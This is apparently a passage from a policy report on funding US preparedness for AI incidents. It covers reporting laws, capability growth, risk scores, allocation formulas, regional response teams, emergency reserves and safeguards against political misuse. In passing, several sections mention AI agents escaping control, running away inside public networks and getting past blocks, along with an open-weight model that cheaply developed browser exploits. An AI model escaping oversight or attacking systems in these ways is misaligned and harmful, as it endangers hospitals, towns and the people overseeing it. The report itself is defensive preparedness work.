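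New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gives developers only 72 hours to report but was not due to take effect until 2027. The European Union's AI Act ties reports more closely to place. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office in Brussels instead. The division is sensible, since an escaped agent may not have an obvious location the way a failed water system does. But these reports go to regulators, and a country is too large a unit for deciding which city needs an analyst.

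California may soon collect more incident information. In November 2026 the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. Adding the place of harm to each report would be an easy improvement, though it would take several years of reports to tell whether a state's incidents reflect higher risk or chance.

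### What a yearly score would miss

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of software task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in the latest tests, which used newer and harder tasks.

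Recipients of the 2026 homeland security grants have about three years to finish their projects. If the pace held for 36 months, the length of task would double ten times:

2^(36 ÷ 3.6) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If the length of the software tasks AI can complete grew about tenfold between one annual risk score and the next, it would grow about 1,000-fold in three years. This is not a forecast. For 2019 to 2025, METR had found a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean a 35-fold increase in three years. METR (2026) also noted that the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Because the measure covers software work, even a 1,000-fold increase would not mean 1,000 times as many attacks.

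Faster AI progress makes a relative risk score outdated only if risk grows more in some places than in others. If risk rises equally everywhere, the score stays accurate, but the total fund may be far too small.

Falling attack costs could cause such a shift. Suppose a criminal group expects to collect $200,000 on average from attacking a large hospital system and $10,000 from attacking a small town. If an attack takes $30,000 worth of skilled work, only the hospital system is worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $3,000, the town becomes a profitable target too. But because the town has no history of attacks, a threat score based on past attacks would still be close to zero, and so would a total score that multiplied the threat score by the other components.

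AI models can already develop some cyberattacks cheaply. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to develop attacks on the flaws they repaired. The model produced working attacks on six versions before users would have received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

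New hacking abilities also spread quickly. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). By either estimate, an ability that only one company's model has when officials calculate a yearly score could be available to any criminal before they calculate the next.

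By June 2026, FEMA was already taking grant applications and the expected amounts had been published, so those amounts could not have reflected what emerged later that year. The Hugging Face breach became public in July and the Medicare breach in September. In October, just after the deadline for awards, there was a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialize, and cites reports that emergency response teams were under strain.

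Scoring more often would only partly solve the problem. It would make it even harder for states to keep analysts on the payroll, and monthly or quarterly counts of rare incidents would be mostly noise.

### Indicators that change slowly

Supporters of scoring can reply that a government doesn't need to predict threats to find its most vulnerable places. Old software, a shortage of security staff and dependence on a single hospital can all be measured, and they usually change slowly. For example, a town running an unsupported operating system in January will probably still be running it in December.

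Cheaper attacks strengthen this reply, because if nearly every target becomes worth attacking, threat will differ less from place to place and leaving it out of the scores will matter less. DHS once gave every place the same vulnerability score and ranked them on threat and consequence. An AI fund could do the same with threat and rank places on vulnerability and consequence.

Take a city hospital and a rural one that face the same chance of an attack, *t*. An attack on the city hospital has a 20% chance of success and would cost $10 million. An attack on the rural hospital has a 50% chance of success and would cost $6 million, because the hospital is smaller but its patients have nowhere else to go:

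city hospital: *t* × 0.20 × $10 million = *t* × $2 million

rural hospital: *t* × 0.50 × $6 million = *t* × $3 million

The rural hospital has 60% of the combined risk whether *t* is 5% or 50%. Officials could divide money between the two without knowing how capable next year's models will be.

This is a good argument for scoring cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, but the data are less ready than it implies. The Federation of American Scientists cites more than 450,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs nationwide and a 2024 survey in which six in ten public sector professionals called the AI skills gap their biggest obstacle to using AI tools. These are national figures, and a fund would need similar ones for each county. Vacancy counts can also mislead, because a town that has never created a cybersecurity post has no vacancies. A government could instead count security staff per thousand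 computers.

The risk that a slow-changing indicator represents can also change while its value stays the same. Installing updates a month late was a modest risk when attackers needed longer than that to exploit a newly published flaw. The risk is much larger when a model can exploit the flaw for $1,000 before the update arrives. A county's average delay might stay at 30 days, but the formula should give it far more weight than before. Officials would therefore have to review the weights often, even if they collected the data only every few years.

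Giving towns more money for their weaknesses can discourage them from fixing those weaknesses. If old software raises a town's score, replacing it lowers the next award, and a town that expects this may delay the replacement. Holding the score fixed for the life of a grant would reduce this effect, and doing so is easier to justify for an indicator that barely changes.

Such a score would capture little of the risk from biological misuse and runaway agents. Hospital capacity would help show where an epidemic would do the most damage, and old software would show which towns' systems a runaway agent could most easily enter. But nothing on the list would have pointed to the research network where the Hugging Face breach began, which belonged to one of the world's best-funded AI companies.

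## Ways to divide an AI incident preparedness fund

The United States has some public and private money for AI preparedness. Most of it pays for testing models or helping people adopt AI. Little of it would help a town whose network an AI agent had just entered.

### What existing programs pay for

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, work with industry to prepare incident response teams for AI. The teams' procedures and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment they take to a site, would have to account for AI. The plan also encouraged CISA to update its playbooks for cyber incidents. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* adds that agencies' security chiefs would have to coordinate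 with their chief AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI.

In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the NIST center by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting agents down and notifying the government. The guidance provides no money and would do little for a county dealing with a break-in. However, the government needs staff to receive the notifications and act on them.

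CAISI's own budget is small. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million for fiscal year 2026 and reports a request for $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut laboratory funding at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June, a House committee approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Britain started its equivalent, now the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million in 2023.

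The National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to give every state and territory the same amount. NSF's *TechAccess* (2026) offers $1 million a year for three years to one "coordination hub" in each of the 56 states and territories. NSF will choose ten hubs first, then 20, then the rest. The hubs will cost $168 million in total, or $224 million if all of them get an optional fourth year. NSF also plans to spend up to $3 million a year on a national coordinator and $5 million to $10 million on each of a series of competitions. Incident response is not among the hubs' main duties, which are to help schools, businesses and local governments adopt AI. Equal awards suit that work fairly well, since a small coordinating office costs about the same in Vermont as in Texas.

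Anthropic offers security help as credits for its Claude models rather than as cash. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) says that the company will cap the group at 100 members. Despite that headline, StateScoop reports that participants use Anthropic's public models and that a separate program provides access to Mythos, a restricted model. Anthropic says one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. A town with no security staff would still need money to pay someone to fix the vulnerabilities the model found, since the credits can't cover a salary.

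A bill in Congress proposes public funding for a similar idea. The AI Cyber Defense Act would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031 to give critical infrastructure operators free access to advanced AI models and technical help, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). Operators would apply, and nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small ones would have priority. The money would help prevent incidents more than respond to them, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting $707 million from CISA, which MeriTalk reported already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025.

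### A proposal for ten state pilots

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a program closer to an AI preparedness grant. Congress would provide $55 million over three years for ten statewide pilots, run by CISA. That would allow about $5 million for each state and leave $5 million for administration.

Each pilot would have to produce a working AI application and reduce one of three risks: cyberattacks, excessive energy use or breaches of data privacy. For example, a state might use AI to help maintain wastewater plants and spend part of the grant on training operators and encrypting data. The state would report which risks it found, how it ranked and addressed them and, once the system was in use, whether the measures worked. The states would meet twice a year and publish their tools for others to copy.

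The proposal gives several reasons for starting with ten states. Bringing all 50 up to a common standard would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the states start from very different positions. Advice on AI also goes out of date quickly, so a national program could spend heavily on practices that soon needed replacing. If one pilot runs into an obstacle, CISA can change its guidance before the other 49 states face it.

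The amounts are a good reason to run a pilot. With $55 million, each participating state would have about $1.7 million a year, enough to hire a team and buy equipment. Dividing the same money equally among 52 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) would give each about $350,000 a year.

But the proposal does not specify how to choose the ten states. If CISA picked the best applications, it would probably favor states that already had capable staff, and their results might not carry over to other states. The proposal also includes no national response team or emergency reserve. It would do little for a town that uses no AI but is attacked by someone else's AI agent. Few energy projects would prepare anyone for an AI incident, although energy use matters for a state's power grid. The proposal is mainly a plan for adopting AI safely, and a preparedness fund would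 need other parts.

### What $200 million would buy

Suppose Congress created an AI incident fund of $200 million a year. That is two-thirds of the $300 million a year that state and local associations requested for cybersecurity grants (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026), and less than a third of the proposed cut to CISA.

The table shows what would happen if the law guaranteed the same 52 jurisdictions a minimum at each of the three percentages Congress has used in earlier programs. The last column assumes that states must pass 80% of the money to local governments, as they do under the existing grants.

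| Minimum | Each jurisdiction | All 52 | Left to divide | State's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | $0.7 million | $36.4 million | $163.6 million | $140,000 |
| 0.75% | $1.5 million | $78 million | $122 million | $300,000 |
| 1% | $2 million | $104 million | $96 million | $400,000 |

The median information security analyst earned $124,910 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With benefits, a low estimate of the cost to an employer is $150,000 per analyst, so a five-person team costs at least $750,000 a year. The 0.35% minimum would not quite pay for one team, while the 0.75% minimum would pay for two. But a state that received only the minimum could not hire a team with the 20% it kept, even under the 1% rule, which sets aside more than half of the fund.

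The next table compares four ways to divide the money among three invented states. The large state has 12% of the population and 20% of the estimated risk, the medium state has 2% and 1.5%, and the small state has 0.2% and 0.1%.

| Rule | Large state | Medium state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.8 million | $3.8 million | $3.8 million |
| 1% minimum, rest by population | $13.5 million | $3.9 million | $2.2 million |
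| Population only | $24 million | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Risk score only | $40 million | $3 million | $0.2 million |

The medium state gets between $3 million and $4 million under every rule. The choice of rule matters much more to the other two. The large state could get ten times as much under one rule as under another, and the small state could get too little to hire a team.

### Minimums and weak networks

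The best case for guaranteeing every state some funding is that a weak network can endanger stronger ones. Suppose 100 towns connect to the same state benefits system, and each has a 1% chance per year of a breach that lets an intruder into the system. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 63%. Securing 90 of the towns so that each one's chance falls to 0.1% lowers the total to 17%, and the other ten then account for more than half of the remaining risk. Securing those ten to the same level brings the total below 10%.

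Recent attacks suggest that basic protection would also help against attackers who use AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 campaign in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. In November, CISA issued an alert about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's view that these tools make attacks faster and larger in scale but target the same vulnerabilities as before. Small governments can therefore become safer with ordinary defenses, although they need to install updates faster than they once did.

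However, a state could spend its minimum on a conference and leave the ten towns as they were. Guaranteeing a minimum level of protection would make more sense. Any government connected to a shared system would have to use multi-factor authentication and keep working backups, and the fund would cover the cost for governments that could not afford to. A state with many weak connections would then get more than a state with few. Cutting the link between a town and the shared system, or limiting what an intruder could reach through it, might be cheaper still.

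Officials from smaller governments could fairly object that a standard would be hard for them to meet. Technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee have argued that federal money helps smaller governments defend against faster, AI-powered attacks, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). These leaders have an interest in the money, but an unfunded standard would leave the poorest towns disconnected or in breach.

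### Population, risk scores and competition

Dividing the fund by population is the easiest rule to defend in a legislature. It needs no estimate of how capable next year's models will be, and it roughly tracks how many people depend on public computer systems. Its main weakness is that small states get too little. The small state's $400,000 would not pay for three analysts. Ten states of that size could pool their $4 million to fund five teams, but they would have to agree on where the teams worked and whom they helped first. A fund could encourage pooling by paying a higher share of the cost of joint projects, as the cybersecurity grants did.

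Officials can use a risk score to find a hospital with old software and no other emergency room nearby, which population figures would not show. This is useful for cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, which usually do harm in a particular place. But nobody has good county-level data on most of these weaknesses, and the right weights could change within a year. Officials can limit the errors from poor data by sorting places into two or three broad groups, as FEMA did for its counter-drone grants. They can also leave threat out of the score and rank places by vulnerability and consequence. A crude score of this kind would probably work better than population for those two risks, though no one has tested it.

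Competition lets a government compare actual projects and reject bad ones, because applicants must say what they would do with the money. But writing an application takes time that small governments don't have. If 2,000 towns each spent $20,000 of staff time competing for 200 grants, the applications would cost $40 million, a fifth of the fund, and 1,800 towns would get nothing. As the BRIC program showed, the towns that give up or never apply may be the ones that most need help.

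Officials could answer part of this objection with a two-page application and a lottery among the projects that meet a basic standard. The lottery would not favor brilliant projects over good ones, but reviewers often cannot tell them apart. It would remove most of the reward for skilled grant writing and make it much easier to measure what the grants achieved. Competition seems best suited to a small part of the fund that pays for experiments, where the purpose is to choose only some applicants.

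### Funding by task

A government can start by deciding which jobs need doing and who is best placed to do them, rather than which places should get the money, as in the designs so far. It would then divide by place only the part that has to be local. The think tank CNAS (2025) takes a similar approach to federal capacity, arguing that the government must be able to detect and analyze AI risks, adapt its policies and respond to serious incidents.

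One way to divide the $200 million by task would be:

| Task | Yearly amount | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| National monitoring and response | $30 million | 100 staff, plus $15 million for computing, tools and exercises |
| Ten regional teams | $40 million | For each region, five analysts, 15 responders and $1 million for travel and equipment |
| Local basics | $100 million | Multi-factor authentication, backups, access logs and isolation of critical networks |
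| Emergency reserve | $30 million | Extra help when an incident is too large for the permanent teams |

The staffing figures use the same $150,000 per person. The split is a judgment, because no study has compared the return on funding these tasks for AI incidents.

#### Why share the specialists

Sharing monitoring desks across jurisdictions saves money because each desk has a minimum size. A five-person desk in each of 52 jurisdictions would cost $39 million a year, while ten regional desks of the same size would cost $7.5 million. An analyst on a shared desk who notices an agent getting past a block in one state can also warn the others the same day, whereas separate teams might each treat the attempt as an isolated case. A small state's own specialists might go months without handling an AI incident because such incidents are still rare.

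Many local governments cannot build such a team themselves. A significant percentage report having fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's pilot will test whether OpenAI's models can help state and local governments find weaknesses and decide which to fix first.

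If the models do much of this work well, a regional desk may need fewer people. In StateTech's *Tech Trends* (2026), Aaron McCray of the technology seller CDW argues that states should expand their security through AI automation instead of hiring more people. CDW owns the magazine and would profit from that advice, but he could still be right. A fund should therefore set targets for coverage, such as hours of monitoring, and let the teams decide how many people and how much computing they need.

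The national team would handle risks that can't usefully be assigned to a location. It could receive reports from AI developers, work out which public systems an escaped agent might have reached, and contact the agencies that run them. It would also give AI companies a staffed contact point, which might have saved five days in the Medicare case.

#### What could go wrong with a national team

Relying on a shared source of expertise also carries a risk, because one budget decision can end the service for every state at once. A state that has trained its own staff keeps at least some of them. States have already faced this risk with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives state and local governments shared cybersecurity support. It lost its federal funding, and GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reports that Senator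 Mark Warner of Virginia has introduced a bill to restore the funding.

A distant team may also lack local knowledge or have too few people. It may know exactly how an agent entered a hospital's network but not which machine runs the oxygen supply. If a faulty update disabled pumps in 50 cities on the same day, even a good national team would have to leave most of them waiting.

Regional teams would partly solve both problems. Their staff could visit the water plants and hospitals in their area before an incident, and contracts lasting several years would make sudden cuts harder. The local money would also continue if Congress closed the national team. Regional teams cost more than a single national center, but they give some protection against political changes as well as technical failures.

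#### Dividing the local money

A broad vulnerability and consequence score with a low floor would work reasonably well for dividing the $100 million for local basics. A floor of 0.35% would guarantee each jurisdiction $350,000 and use at most $18.2 million in total. A specialist team costs more than $350,000, but the regional teams would already fill that role. The floor would only have to pay for things a small government can buy in small amounts, such as login devices and backups.

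Tennessee's cybersecurity grants cost about $234 for each device they protected, if the whole cost, including training, is divided among the devices. At that price, even $100 million would protect only about 427,000 devices. A government that wanted to cover every town would need a larger fund or have to start with systems whose failure could hurt people.

Fixing shares by task can be as rigid as fixing them by state. If lawmakers reserved $30 million for national monitoring and AI developers became much better at detecting incidents themselves, some of that money might do more good in local governments. The law could let officials move up to a tenth of the fund between tasks each year if they published their reasons. This would let them correct a poor split without letting them empty one part of the fund.

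### A reserve for emergencies

Grants that take three years to spend cannot pay for an immediate response to an attack. Without a reserve, officials have to take the money from other grant recipients, as the CDC did when it cut preparedness grants nationwide to respond to Zika.

The right size for a reserve depends on how often large incidents happen and whether they happen together. Suppose each incident needs $10 million of extra help and there are 1.5 a year on average. If they are independent, a reserve of $30 million would be enough in about 93% of years. If they instead come in groups of five, because five cities use the same supplier, and one group occurs every three or four years, the average is still 1.5 a year, but the reserve would run short in about 26% of years.

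A larger reserve would cover more of those years but leave less money for prevention in all the others. It might be better to keep $30 million, carry unspent money forward up to a limit of perhaps $60 million, and ask Congress for more after a disaster. Anything above the limit would go to local basics the following year. This would also make the reserve less tempting to lawmakers looking for unused money.

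An administration could also use the reserve to reward its allies, since officials must make emergency decisions quickly and with little information. The law should define in advance what counts as an emergency. For example, it could release money when an incident disables an emergency service for more than 12 hours or affects public systems in three or more states. A state that met the test would be entitled to a first payment within days, and officials would have to publish the evidence for any further payment within a month. These triggers are untested and might be too strict, so Congress should review them after their first use.

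### Safeguards against past failures

Courts and auditors have tested some possible safeguards on earlier grants. Others are inferences from what went wrong.

#### Published amounts and limits on discretion

Publishing expected awards before the final decision has the strongest record, because the court used the published amounts to undo the 2025 reallocation. An AI fund should also publish its weights, data and calculations, so that any state can reproduce its own award. This would presumably expose smaller manipulations, because a change is harder to hide when 52 budget offices can check the arithmetic.

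Courts have also upheld limits on what officials may consider, ruling against both the 2025 cuts and the 2026 election conditions. An AI fund would need similar protection because, as CyberScoop reported, the AI Action Plan contains repeated signs that the administration intends to limit federal AI funding for states that don't share its deregulatory approach. Without it, a state could lose its monitoring team because it had passed an AI safety law.

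The law should therefore list the factors that may affect an award and rule out conditions unrelated to AI incidents. The list has to cover accidents as well as attacks, because a phrase like "acts of terrorism" would exclude most incidents involving runaway agents. It also has to be specific, because a court could enforce very little under a phrase as broad as "AI readiness."

#### Testing the score

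Before using a score, officials should check whether reasonable changes in its assumptions alter the awards. Suppose a fund uses a weighted average of two indicators, old software and dependence on a single hospital. One county scores 80 for software and 40 for hospital dependence, while another scores 40 and 70. With equal weights, the first county leads by 60 to 55. If the hospital indicator counts for 60% instead of 50%, the second leads by 58 to 56. Nobody could know which weight was right, so the two counties should get the same amount.

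GAO showed in 2008 that this kind of test can find fragile rankings. The claim that awards would improve if officials had to act on the results is still an inference. The law could require officials to publish the awards under several sets of weights and to treat places as tied when their order kept changing across those sets.

Outside review has a more mixed record. The experts who examined FEMA's formula in 2023 found weaknesses, yet FEMA still used some of the indicators they had questioned. A reviewer therefore needs some power to make officials respond, such as a rule requiring officials to answer each recommendation before the next round. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed board that could do this work, though reviewing how grants are divided would be an unusual job for such a board.

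#### Limits on yearly changes

A limit on yearly losses would protect teams from losing their salaries after a small change in a score. If no state's share of the fund could fall by more than 15% in a year, a state with a $10 million award would keep at least $8.5 million as long as the fund stayed the same size. The limit should apply to shares rather than to dollar amounts because Congress may cut the fund, and no formula can then protect every award.

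Limits also delay money for places where risk is rising. If awards could rise by no more than 15% a year, a state whose risk suddenly doubled would wait five years for its award to double. It would be better to limit only losses and use the reserve for urgent increases until the formula reflects the higher risk. FEMA has tried to make UASI awards steadier with funding bands, but combining a limit on losses with a reserve is this report's inference.

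#### Evaluation from the first year

Unlike the homeland security grants, an AI fund can still plan its evaluation before it spends anything. NSF's hubs show how easily a government could do this. NSF will fund ten hubs, then 20, then the rest, so some states will wait at least a year longer than others. Choosing the first ten by lottery from acceptable applicants would make the states still waiting a fair comparison group, because any later difference between the groups may reflect the quality of the applicants if NSF chooses the strongest proposals instead.

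States are too few and too varied for a precise test of whether grants prevent incidents, so an AI fund should assign grants to towns at random. Suppose that 4% of towns without grants suffer a serious breach each year and that grants cut the rate by 30%. With 1,000 towns in each group, we would expect 40 breaches in a year without grants and 28 with them, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. With 5,000 towns in each group, we would expect 200 and 140, which would be strong evidence that the grants worked.

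Simulated attacks could give an answer sooner. If authorized testers got into 40% of the waiting towns and 28% of the protected ones, a trial with 300 towns in each group would show the difference about as clearly as a trial that counted real breaches with 5,000 in each group. The simulations would have to resemble real attacks by criminals and AI agents, and the testers would have to update them as models improved. Researchers have long used random assignment to test medicines and social programs, but the audits of SHSP, UASI and SLCGP contain no example of it. Its value for AI preparedness is therefore also an inference, but testing it would cost a modest 1% of the fund, or $2 million a year.
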